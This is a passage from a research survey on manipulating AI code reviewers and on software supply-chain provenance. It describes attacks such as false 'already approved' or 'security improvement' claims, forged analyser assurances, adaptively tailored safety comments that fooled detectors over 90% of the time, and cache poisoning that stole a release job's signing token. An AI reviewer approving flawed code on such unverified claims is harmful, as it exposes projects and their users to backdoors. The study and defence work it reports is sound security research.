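The table gives each agent's overall rejection rate and its rates for two kinds of description. The first falsely presents the change as a security improvement, a claim the agent can check by reading the diff. The second says that someone has already approved the decision.

| Agent | All descriptions | "Security improvement" | "Already approved" |
|---|---|---|---|
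| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 83% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 83% | 90% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 67% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 53% | 91% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% | 62% | 14% |
| Grok Code Fast | 39% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 36% | 36% | 43% |

Five of the eight agents rejected far fewer changes when the description cited an earlier approval. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected nearly everything, whatever the description said.

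The agents that deferred to the claimed approval didn't need to know whether it was real. Approving a design doesn't make the code that implements it safe, and the flaw was visible in the code either way. In ordinary work, an earlier approval is a good reason not to reopen a settled decision, and the weaker agents may have mistakenly applied that habit when judging whether the code was safe.

Whether an agent can check a claim explains only part of the results. An appeal to an outside expert is as hard to verify as an earlier approval, yet DeepSeek rejected every change that included one and GLM-5 rejected 93%. Reading the code lets an agent at least partly test a claim that the change fixes a bug, but DeepSeek rejected only 40% of those changes and Kimi 32%.

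Some of these percentages rest on very few reviews. Judging by the published standard errors, DeepSeek's 18% is two rejections out of 11 and Kimi's 14% is four out of 28. DeepSeek rejected 10 of 11 changes presented as security improvements, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap between two and 10, but it could easily explain smaller gaps. The number of changes also differs between descriptions, so some of the differences in rejection rates may come from the code.

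### How the selection affects the scores

The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano to filter a larger collection down to harder cases, then included both among the eight agents they evaluated. This lowers the two models' scores, because the filter favours changes they had failed to reject. Suppose two models each independently reject half of all changes, and a filter keeps only the changes that at least one of them approved. This removes the quarter that both rejected. Each model's rejection rate on the remaining three quarters is 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 33%, down from 50%, even though the models haven't changed.

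Haiku rejected 88% of changes described as tidying up, and GPT-5.4-nano rejected 12%. The rates were 83% and 13% for false claims about test coverage, and 80% and 17% for emotional appeals. Each pair adds up to roughly 100%, which suggests that nearly every change in the set had fooled exactly one of the two agents. GPT-5.4-nano's low rate on a particular description may therefore mean only that Haiku did well on it. The other six agents are a better guide, and their average rejection rate, with each agent counted equally, is about 80% for false claims of security improvements and 53% for false claims of earlier approval.

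The agents received no information about the author's reputation or the maintainers' identities. This helps separate the effect of approval claims from the effect of author names, but a real attacker could use both. Each agent reviewed each pull request once, with no memory of earlier ones, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker revises a rejected description and tries again.

Other features of the benchmark could make the agents look better than they are. The original fixes are public and may be in a model's training data. The benchmark includes harmless pull requests to detect agents that reject too much, but these are all straightforward security fixes, and an agent might wrongly reject many more of the ambiguous changes that real projects receive.

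### False reports from an analysis tool

Developers often give an AI reviewer the output of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. *Trusting the Tool* tested how models respond when that output is false. The researchers wrote an analyser that lists a function's risky operations, such as reading from an array, and notes which checks protect each one and which are missing. They then gave models the vulnerable and repaired versions of functions from PrimeVul, the collection Shahriar and colleagues also used, and varied only the analyser's notes.

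The study covers 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 reviews. On vulnerable versions, a false assurance stated that the missing check was present and cited a line number, while on repaired versions, a false alarm stated that a check was missing when the code contained it. A model could refute either note by reading the function. The same models also reviewed the same functions with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of notes alone can't explain a difference between the results for true and false notes.

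DeepSeek's chat model detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly cleared, from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm directed the model to the relevant line, where it found the check. *Trusting the Tool* repeated the comparison on seven newer models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

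Accuracy can hide a model's deference to the notes, because a model that already flags almost everything has little room to respond to an alarm. The researchers therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes

alarm shift = share judged vulnerable with false alarms − share judged vulnerable with true notes

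asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The researchers calculated the assurance shift on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on repaired ones. Across the seven newer models, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06, so false alarms tended to push verdicts away from the false claim. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). The researchers had written down this prediction and the analysis before running those models.

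If the false notes had only changed how willing the models were to flag code, as the surrounding text mostly did in Shahriar's study, assurances and alarms would have shifted verdicts about equally, with an asymmetry near zero. The effect of a claim about a specific line also seems to depend on whether it gives the model a reason to look at that line.

### Why assurances get less scrutiny

DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. The model can refute an alarm by finding one check, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that no such check exists, which may explain the difference.

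The researchers tested this by asking the same model to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognize a false assurance when asked to check it. The difficulty still had some effect. Among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of the repaired versions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

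The same test suggests that careful checking doesn't fully explain the model's scepticism towards alarms. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true statements that a check was present. Such a model may therefore dismiss some of the real warnings that a project passes to it.

The prompt gave the models some reason to believe the notes, since it described the analysis as exact for the function's code. A contributor's claim that "the analyser found nothing" wouldn't normally come with that endorsement, so the effect may not be as large for pull request descriptions. But the endorsement can't easily explain the asymmetry, because it applied to alarms as well. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and all of them received each function in isolation.

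Rewording the notes did not reliably help. When the researchers presented each assurance as a claim that still needed verifying, DeepSeek's accuracy on the vulnerable functions with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On a fresh set of functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Printing the cited line next to the claim didn't help, even though the line plainly contradicted the claim. Checking the claims in a separate step raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs, but the gain for a second model, qwen-plus, was half as large and not statistically significant.

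### Thornton's test of misleading comments

A contributor can also put a false assurance in a code comment, where it remains after the merge. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether this works.

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short samples of Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw. Eight models reviewed every sample with no comments, then with a comment saying, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. The comments were the same for every model, and Thornton didn't revise them in response to the models' answers.

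| Model | Flaws detected without comments | Then missed with the misleading comment | Newly detected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95 of 100 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 of 99 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 of 99 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89 of 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 72 of 75 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 of 100 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70 of 100 | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53 of 100 | 12 | 17 |

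No model's overall detection rate changed significantly. The weaker models changed their verdicts on many samples, but about equally often in both directions, which is what random variation would produce.

The test was large enough to detect a big effect but could have missed a small one. If a comment made a model miss five flaws it otherwise caught, and catch none it otherwise missed, the standard test for paired results would give *p* = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Thornton also tried more elaborate comments, such as detailed records of an invented security review, but only on 30 samples. These samples were easier than the rest and included no Java, so the results are weak evidence that elaborate comments fail.

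The scoring may also have hidden part of the effect. Thornton's program counted a flaw as detected if the answer contained a keyword for it. A model that repeated a comment's claim of "no injection risk" and called the code safe could therefore get credit for finding the injection flaw. This error can occur only when there is a comment to repeat, so it would make misleading comments look less harmful, although Thornton argues that the scoring favours neither condition because both used the same keywords. A manual check of answers to the elaborate comments found one such case in 14. If the true rate were similar for the simpler comments, the error could hide a loss of several points.

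### ALIBI's adaptive attacker

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested an attacker that learns from the reviewer's answers. An AI coding agent wrote 125 working C and C++ functions that could each crash by using an invalid pointer. The agent then added false safety comments and revised them based on a vulnerability detector's explanation of its verdict. The attack counted as successful if any of up to 60 comments made the detector call the function safe.

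Two of the four detectors, OpenVul and VulnLLM-R, are small models trained for security work. The other two build on older OpenAI models. Vul-RAG uses GPT-4o-mini and looks up similar past vulnerabilities, and VulTrial has several copies of GPT-4o debate the code.

The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the functions that each detector had correctly flagged. For comparison, the researchers tried a single fixed comment stating that the pointer was safe. It succeeded on 3% to 17%, and the detectors often dismissed it as unverifiable.

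In the first round, the attacker wrote ten comments in response to the detector's reasoning, before revising any of them. The table compares that round with 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed if each had the fixed comment's success rate *p*.

| Detector | One fixed comment | Ten attempts at that rate (calculated) | Ten tailored comments | After up to five revisions |
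|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul-RAG | 2.6% | 23% | 43.2% | 95.5% |
| VulnLLM-R | 6.3% | 48% | 62.8% | 91.2% |
| OpenVul | 10.5% | 67% | 81.7% | 97.4% |
| VulTrial | 17.3% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

Much of the first round's success could therefore come from having ten attempts. The calculation probably overstates this, because a detector that resists one comment on a function is likely to resist similar ones. Tailoring also helped, since a short note written for the particular function and detector succeeded 32% of the time on its first attempt, compared with about 9% for the fixed comment.

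The comments that worked typically claimed that code elsewhere in the program guaranteed the pointer's safety, which the detector could not check because it could not see that code. Invented test results were the least persuasive of the ten kinds of comment, eventually succeeding in 46% of cases, against 70% to 74% for invented reports from analysis tools. One detector reasoned that passing tests might not cover every situation, which is a sensible response even when the results are real.

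### Why the two studies differ

The studies found that a fixed comment made models miss flaws at similar rates. In Thornton's table, the models missed a total of 48 of the 634 flaws they had previously detected, or 7.6%. In ALIBI, the fixed comment hid 39 of 438, or 8.9%. Thornton also counted newly detected flaws, which balanced the losses, and concluded that the comments had no significant effect. Wu and Nita-Rotaru counted only losses, so some of their successes with the fixed comment may also be random changes of verdict.

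The large difference appears once the attacker can adapt, which Thornton explicitly left out. An attack with up to 60 attempts also measures something different from a test with one. Thornton's figures are more relevant to a project that wants to know how many flaws a careless or boastful comment will hide, and ALIBI's to one that expects a determined attacker with a copy of its reviewer.

The kind of flaw probably matters too. Many of Thornton's samples contained flaws that a model can recognise within a few lines, such as a database query assembled from a user's input. Whether a pointer can be empty often depends on code elsewhere, so a comment about that code supplies information the detector lacks. ALIBI also had success rates of 73% to 100% on a second kind of memory error, but that kind can depend on code elsewhere too.

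Model strength is a less certain explanation. None of ALIBI's detectors used a leading 2026 model, so its success rates may not apply to one. But Thornton's weakest model detected only 53% of the flaws and still showed no overall harm from the comments. Running ALIBI's attack on Thornton's strongest models, and scoring their verdicts instead of keywords, would help settle whether model strength matters.

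ALIBI's attacker could also query the detector as often as it liked and read the detector's reasoning each time, which an outsider may not be able to do. Someone could do this privately with a freely available reviewer, but if the reviewer runs only on the project's own pull requests, a maintainer might notice a contributor who kept rewriting the same comment. The attacker may not need many attempts, though. With the five most useful kinds of comment, about ten queries were enough to succeed on more than half the functions for every detector.

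The two studies also seem to give opposite advice about removing comments. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. The evidence is thin, since Claude's and GPT-5.2's rates rose by about three and four points. Wu and Nita-Rotaru also preferred to keep useful comments, but used a separate model to remove only those it couldn't confirm from the visible code. The attack's success rate fell below 3% on all four detectors, but the researchers tested the filter on comments written before it was in place. An attacker who adapted to the filter might do better.

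Thornton got the best results by adding the findings of a real static analyser to the prompt, which raised detection to 96.9%. In *Trusting the Tool*, showing all the true notes improved accuracy by only two points. Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw in the samples, so the added findings could point the model almost directly to the answer. They were also warnings, which models are more likely to check than other tool output.

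## Claude Code and CodeRabbit with and without the metadata

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a short piece of code in a prompt that researchers had written. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested two complete review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on changes to real projects. They then removed the metadata piece by piece to see which detections came back.

The paper's March 2026 preprint reports tests of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's chat interface. The version accepted for ICSE 2027, a leading software engineering conference, reports tests of Claude Code and CodeRabbit on a larger set of projects, and its totals differ from the preprint's.

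### Telling a model that the code is secure

The first study gave six models 497 source files to read, without a repository or review tool. Of these files, 247 had a known vulnerability and 250 contained the repaired code. The study used five framings: a neutral request, a weak or strong statement that the code had no bugs, and a weak or strong statement that it had a bug.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files under the neutral request and 3.6% when the prompt included a strong claim that the code was secure. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell less, from 95.7% to 88.8%.

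A model can issue a warning without having found the actual flaw. For the preprint, researchers compared four models' warnings with the official fixes and counted how often a model had identified the real problem.

| Model | Flagged, neutral | Flagged, told secure | Real flaw identified, neutral | Real flaw identified, told secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
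| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |

With the assertion, DeepSeek stopped flagging over 40% of the vulnerable files, but its rate of finding the real flaw fell by less than four percentage points, so most of the warnings it dropped were wrong. GPT-4o-mini lost most of its correct findings, going from about 77 files in which it found the real flaw to 8.

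Statements that the code had a bug had much less effect. In the preprint, the strong version raised false positive rates on repaired files by at most 13.6 points, and the researchers conclude that reassurance biases models far more than warnings do. Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, because GPT-4o-mini already flagged 96.8% of the repaired files and its rate had little room to rise. The matched true and false notes in *Trusting the Tool* are better evidence for the same conclusion.

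### Thirty-three old vulnerabilities

In the second study, the researchers prepared changes that undid the fixes for 33 publicly known vulnerabilities in 20 projects. Claude Code reviewed 17 of these changes and CodeRabbit 16. Claude Code used the projects' own review instructions in an isolated copy of each repository. According to the preprint, it could read files, use Git and search the web, but the researchers refused its requests to install packages or run code. So it could look up the old fix in the project's history but couldn't run tests to see what the change broke.

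When the accompanying text was not written to persuade, Claude Code accepted one of its 17 changes and CodeRabbit three of its 16. The researchers then had the tools review each of the other 29 changes ten more times. Claude Code accepted a harmful change in 7 of 160 repeat reviews (4%) and CodeRabbit in 11 of 130 (8%).

Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that resubmitting the same plain change is not a workable attack. That is true on average, but all 18 acceptances came from four changes, two for each tool. Those four passed 18 of their 40 repeat reviews, so a single review of one of them was almost as likely to accept it as to reject it.

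The researchers next tested stock claims of authority or correctness. In 264 tests, eight per vulnerability, these claims gained no lasting approval and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. To check whether an approval held, the researchers repeated the review of each accepted change five times. At the rates in the repeat reviews, chance alone would produce about 17 approvals in 264 tests.

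An attacker that adapted its text to the reviewer did far better, and the tools accepted 32 of the 33 harmful changes.

### What removing the metadata restored

The researchers then left the code unchanged and removed the text around it in stages. The table shows how many harmful changes each tool still accepted.

| Text removed | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (persuasive text in place) | 17 | 15 |
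| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| Description, commit message and code comments | 1 | 3 |
| For comparison: plain change, no persuasion | 1 | 3 |

The four changes that passed with all three kinds of text removed are the same four that the tools had accepted without any persuasion. Redaction can't help with these, because the metadata wasn't the reason the tools accepted them. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute the three that CodeRabbit accepted to a bug in the tool. According to the preprint, the one change that Claude Code always accepted reopened a flaw that affects only unusual configurations of the software.

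That leaves 28 changes that passed because of the text, 16 with Claude Code and 12 with CodeRabbit. Full redaction restored all 28 detections. Removing only the description restored 12 of Claude Code's 16 and 4 of CodeRabbit's 12.

In one of the preprint's examples, from strapi, the reviewer rated the security of a harmful change 10 out of 10 when it came with a persuasive description. Given the same code without the description, the reviewer reported a critical concern because the change deleted a validation step without replacing it.

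Recovering 28 out of 28 is a strong result, but the attacker had written the text for a reviewer that would see it. An attacker who knew about the redaction would prepare a different change. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's filter for unconfirmed comments has the same limitation. Full redaction also leaves function and variable names, which can contain claims too. The preprint suggests replacing them with neutral names. Even so, an attacker who can no longer explain the change has to hide the flaw in the code itself, and these tools caught most of the flaws when given only the code.

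Redaction also differs from telling the model to ignore the metadata, which the preprint tried on Copilot. Of 34 harmful changes presented as security improvements, Copilot recommended accepting six and gave mixed advice on another six. When told to ignore the metadata and read only the diff, it rejected all 12.

This looks much better than Shahriar and colleagues' result with Claude, where similar instructions made the attack more successful. But the researchers gave the second prompt only to the 12 failures and did not repeat the first prompt on them, so some of the 12 might have recovered by chance. In the preprint's tests of Claude Code, some reviews still referred to metadata that the model had been told to ignore. The accepted version deletes the commit message and comments instead of asking the model to ignore them.

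### Why the two tools differed

Even without the description, an attacker can use the commit message and the code comments to argue for a change. The researchers removed these one at a time to find out which mattered.

Claude Code still accepted four persuasion-dependent changes after the description was removed. It rejected all four when either the commit message or the comments were also removed, so their acceptance depended on both. CodeRabbit accepted eight without the description. Six of them also depended on both, but one passed with only the comments left and another with only the commit message. These two cases are weak evidence, because CodeRabbit accepted 8% of plain changes on repeat reviews. Even so, redacting the description but not the commit message removes only part of the text an attacker can write.

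It is harder to say why CodeRabbit recovered so much less without the description. Outsiders can't see how it combines the texts or what it looks up in the repository. The two tools also reviewed different vulnerabilities, and CodeRabbit's may have been easier to explain away in a commit message. The samples are also small. If both tools depended equally on the description, a gap at least as large as 12 of 16 versus 4 of 12 would still occur about one time in 20 (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.053).

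### What an honest explanation is worth

Redaction also hides what honest contributors write, and most contributions are honest. *LAURA* (2025), a system that generates review comments, includes the title and description in its prompt because they help a model understand the reason for a change. A diff normally shows only three unchanged lines on either side of an edit. Without Ana's description, a reviewer can still check whether her two lines are safe, but it has to infer which dates she meant to fix.

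But more context doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. Given only the diff, the models found 15% to 31% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised. All eight models did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the diff and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added execution context and test details. This suggests that a short summary of a change helps and that extra technical material can make reviews worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the author's own description, and the benchmark covers review problems in general, not just security.

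None of these studies measured the downsides of redaction. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested redaction only on harmful changes, so a tool that rejected every pull request would have scored perfectly. Redaction would probably cause false alarms on honest changes that look dangerous, such as the removal of a redundant check. Datadog's reviewer handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week with about three false alarms. If redaction raised its false positive rate by one percentage point, developers would get about 100 more false alarms a week.

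A dishonest description can also help the reviewer. Some of the stock claims in the 264 tests raised suspicion, and in one review in the preprint, Claude Code listed the description's misleading security analysis as a problem with the change. A reviewer that never sees the description can't notice that it contradicts the code. This loss looks small compared with the benefit of removing the text, since the tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes when all of it was removed.

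The loss also affects only questions that need the explanation. A project could use the redacted version for the security review and keep the description for judging whether the change does what its author intended, but this would require a second review.

### Why claims of authority failed here

It is surprising that the stock claims failed, given the earlier results. A forged identity alone reversed up to a third of detections in Shahriar and colleagues' simulated pipeline, and invented approvals misled several of the agents tested in *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026). The studies differ in at least four ways, and none of them varied one factor at a time.

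One difference is who appears to be making the claim. In Shahriar's first test, the sentence about the author's rank was part of the review request, so it seemed to come from the person giving the model its task, whom a model has good reason to believe. Manifold's workflow went further, because its instructions gave famous developers special treatment. In the 264 tests, the contributor was vouching for their own change, which is a good reason for doubt.

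The form of the claim matters too. Every commit has a name in the author field, and that name makes no explicit claim about the code. A statement that the change is correct or has an expert's backing can draw scrutiny to why the contributor included it. This may be why a forged name and email address swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the simulated pipeline, while a stated job title had almost no effect on it in C and C++.

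Shahriar's models also saw one function at a time, while Claude Code could open the rest of the project and its history. In the preprint, Claude Code rejected a harmful change to a project called shakapacker even after the attacker had revised the text. The researchers think it did so because the original fix's commit message began with a prominent security warning. A model that sees only an isolated function can't see such a warning. But access to the repository isn't enough to protect a reviewer. The agents in *SEVRA-BENCH* could search the project's files, though not its real history, and the weaker ones still deferred to approvals that didn't exist. Claude Code had access to both the files and the history and still accepted all 17 changes when the attacker adapted its text.

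Stronger models seem to resist bare assertions better. In the first study, Claude Opus 4.5 lost about seven points, while GPT-4o-mini lost more than 93. In Shahriar's study, the author's rank affected commercial models much less than open-weight ones. Resistance doesn't require suspicion. Melo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged deception in about a quarter of its reviews and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%, yet both rejected nearly everything.

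Finally, the studies count success differently. Shahriar and colleagues counted every verdict that changed once, while the 264 tests counted an approval as lasting only if it survived five more reviews. Suppose a claim of authority made a reviewer accept a certain harmful change half the time. An approval would then survive five independent repeats with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so the results would almost always miss the effect. A project that merges after one approval would still be exposed to it. The 264 tests are therefore good evidence that stock claims don't reliably fool these two tools, but weaker evidence that the claims have no influence.

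Claude models appear on both sides of the conflict, so the source of the claim and the access to the repository probably explain most of it. Submitting the same harmful changes to Claude Code many times, varying only a forged author name, would test this directly.

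## What signed provenance proves about a release

Reviewing source code protects users only if the program they install was built from exactly that source. In December 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds learned that attackers had broken into the system that built Orion, the company's network-management product, and planted software there that inserted a backdoor during the build. The backdoor was never in SolarWinds' repository, so a reviewer who read every change there would not have found it. SolarWinds signed the altered updates as it signed all its releases, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

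The signature was valid, and it showed that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since the company signed it. But customers couldn't tell from it which source files had gone into the update or what else had run on the build machine. Build provenance records these facts, usually in an attestation that lists the system that built a file, the source it used and the process it followed.

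The best-known standard for build provenance is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). It lists SolarWinds among the attacks it addresses, but describes its higher levels only as making it harder for such an attacker to forge provenance and stay in the build system. This caution is justified because someone who controls the whole build system can also control the statements it signs.

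### How a build job signs a statement

Most provenance uses a format from in-toto, a framework that began at New York University. Suppose the date library that Ana fixed is about to publish a new version. An in-toto statement about that version has four fields:

- `_type` gives the version of the format.
- `subject` lists the files that the statement is about, each with its hash.
- `predicateType` gives the kind of claim that follows, such as a build record, a vulnerability scan or a code review.
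- `predicate` contains the claim itself.

A signed envelope contains the statement. The hash in the subject ties the statement to one file, so nobody can reuse a clean package's genuine attestation for an altered package.

The signature needs a key, and developers are bad at keeping keys, as the low rates of commit signing show. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. For a project that builds its releases on GitHub, it works like this:

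1. The build job asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
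4. The job signs the statement and throws the private key away.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature. Entries can't be removed, so anyone can later confirm that the job signed while its certificate was valid.

An attacker can't steal such a key from a laptop months later, and a project can watch the log for unexpected signatures. The weak point is the identity token, because any code that can read it while the job is running can obtain a genuine certificate in the project's name.

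### Trusted publishing after the first Shai-Hulud worm

JavaScript developers mostly get their packages from npm, a registry that GitHub owns, and Python developers from PyPI. For years, maintainers uploaded releases with a password or a long-lived access token. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud stole tokens from infected machines and used them to publish infected versions of other packages that the victims maintained. It affected more than 500 packages.

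GitHub responded with advice for maintainers, which Datadog Security Labs explains. The first recommendation was to replace long-lived tokens with trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023 and npm in 2025. A maintainer tells the registry once which repository and workflow file may publish a package. To upload a release, a job presents its identity token from GitHub. If the token matches the registered details, the registry gives the job temporary permission to publish. The maintainer no longer has a long-lived token that a worm could steal.

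Trusted publishing controls who may upload, while provenance records where a file came from. npm adds provenance automatically when a public project on GitHub uses trusted publishing. The attestation that Python projects usually attach only ties the file to the workflow that uploaded it and does not describe the build.

Trusted publishing also depends on the registry recognising the right repository. In early October 2026, GitHub fixed a flaw that the security company Bloom Security had named SlugFest. Spcnet.it's *npm Trusted Publishing sotto attacco* (2026) explains that npm relied on a repository's name, and that after a project renamed its repository, someone else could claim the old name. An attacker could then take over the package without stealing any credentials. Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (2026) reports that the exposed packages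 had 10 million downloads in total. Provenance would have been little help, since a release made this way would presumably have named the repository that users expected.

### One provenance statement, field by field

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the main part of one version's provenance statement. Kurmi works at StepSecurity, which also discovered the tj-actions attack.

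| Field | Value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 | The statement describes a build, not a review or a scan |
| `buildType` | GitHub Actions workflow | How to interpret the fields below |
| `repository` | TanStack/router | The job belonged to TanStack's real repository, not a copy |
| `ref` | `refs/heads/main` | The job ran on the main branch |
| `path` | `.github/workflows/release.yml` | The job was the project's release workflow |
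| `builder.id` | GitHub-hosted machine | GitHub supplied the machine |
| `invocationId` | Run 25691781302, first attempt | Which run to look up in GitHub's records |

Every value in the table was true, but no field proves that the source code was safe, that the tests passed, or that only TanStack's code ran on the machine. The fields also don't identify which workflow step uploaded the package.

The last field is the most useful because it leads to evidence outside the statement. GitHub's record of run 25691781302 shows that the tests failed and the job therefore skipped its publishing step. A legitimate release could not have come from that run. A user who checked only the signature, the repository and the workflow would have had no reason to suspect anything.

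### What happened at TanStack

TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to a pull request opened that morning. The malicious commit behind it named its author as "claude", with an invented email address that had nothing to do with Anthropic's model. GitHub held back the project's ordinary tests until a maintainer approved them, and nobody did. But another job, which measured the size of the finished library, used the `pull_request_target` setting, which lets jobs start without approval and share a cache of files with the project's own jobs. This job ran the attacker's code, which left altered files in the cache. By 11:31 UTC the attacker had closed the pull request, which by then showed no changed files.

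Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged a legitimate fix by someone else, which started the release job. The job fetched the altered files from the cache and ran them. The files read the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. A second legitimate merge set off the same sequence. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official security advisory, lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published between about 19:20 and 19:26.

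The attacker had compromised the build through its cache. The source code TanStack released from was clean, the release workflow was unmodified, and no maintainer had lost a password or token. SLSA (2026) wrote of the attack that "the observations are accurate but the build was compromised". The attestation was true because the malicious code ran inside the real release job. GitHub's token correctly described that job, and Fulcio certified the token's contents.

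Reviewers had little chance to stop this attack on the day it happened, because both merged changes were harmless and nobody approved the harmful pull request. A reviewer could have caught the problem earlier, in the workflow file that ran outsiders' code with access to the shared cache. TanStack admits it had never audited its use of `pull_request_target`, although security researchers had warned about this pattern for years.

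The packages' contents revealed the attack. An outside researcher described the malware publicly about half an hour after the first upload, and StepSecurity's automated package scanner also detected it. Kurmi compared one of the packages with its last clean version. Both versions had the same publisher, but the number of files had risen from 101 to 124 and the unpacked size from 0.87 to 3.2 megabytes. Most of the added size came from one file that the package's own list of contents didn't include.

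The malware stole credentials and spread like the earlier worm, so researchers call it Mini Shai-Hulud. It reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit the same day and later faced a ransom demand. The investigators it hired found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

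### The build levels and the dispute over Level 3

SLSA grades build provenance by how hard it is to forge. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels.

| Build level | What it requires | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package after the build |
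| 3 | The platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Changes during the build |

Kurmi's report and several others described the malicious TanStack packages as carrying valid SLSA Level 3 attestations. According to SLSA, the signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 forbids a build from planting files in another build's cache or reaching the secrets used for signing, and the attacker did both.

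The failure falls just outside SLSA's top level as its requirements are worded, and those requirements predate the attack. The level is easy to mistake because a provenance statement has no field for it. The level belongs to the build platform, so a reader has to know what the platform named in `builder.id` guarantees.

Level 3 would have blocked the route through the cache, but it has limits. On GitHub, a project can approach Level 3 by running its build in a shared workflow that it can't alter, but it then has to trust whoever maintains that workflow. SLSA also doesn't cover whether a project's settings are safe, so Level 3 would still have allowed the job that ran outsiders' code. And if an attacker persuades a maintainer to merge a backdoor, a Level 3 platform will build it and sign accurate provenance for it.

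Stricter provenance checks by users wouldn't have stopped the malicious TanStack packages either. SLSA advises users to check that a package comes from the expected builder, rather than accept any valid attestation. That check catches packages built elsewhere, but the malicious versions came from the builder, repository and workflow that a careful user would have required. An alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught them within minutes. TanStack acknowledges that it was lucky the attacker broke the tests, and that the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

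Rebuilding is a more general check. An independent party builds the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published package. The rebuilder doesn't share the original cache, so a package altered through that cache would not match. This comparison could also have exposed the backdoor in Orion, and a similar check would have revealed the altered build file in the xz release archive. Rebuilding works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical file, and many builds are not.

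### Later attacks with valid provenance

TanStack stopped using `pull_request_target`. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, it also switched off its build caches, pinned every outside component to an exact commit, and planned to require an automated check of workflow files. In June, GitHub made the default settings safer for jobs that use `pull_request_target`. It also began to freeze high-impact npm accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, to give the real owner time to react.

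The attacks continued in August. Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, traced an outbreak across hundreds of packages to one compromised GitHub account. A day later, Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported that a worm called ChainDrop had reached more than 400 packages.

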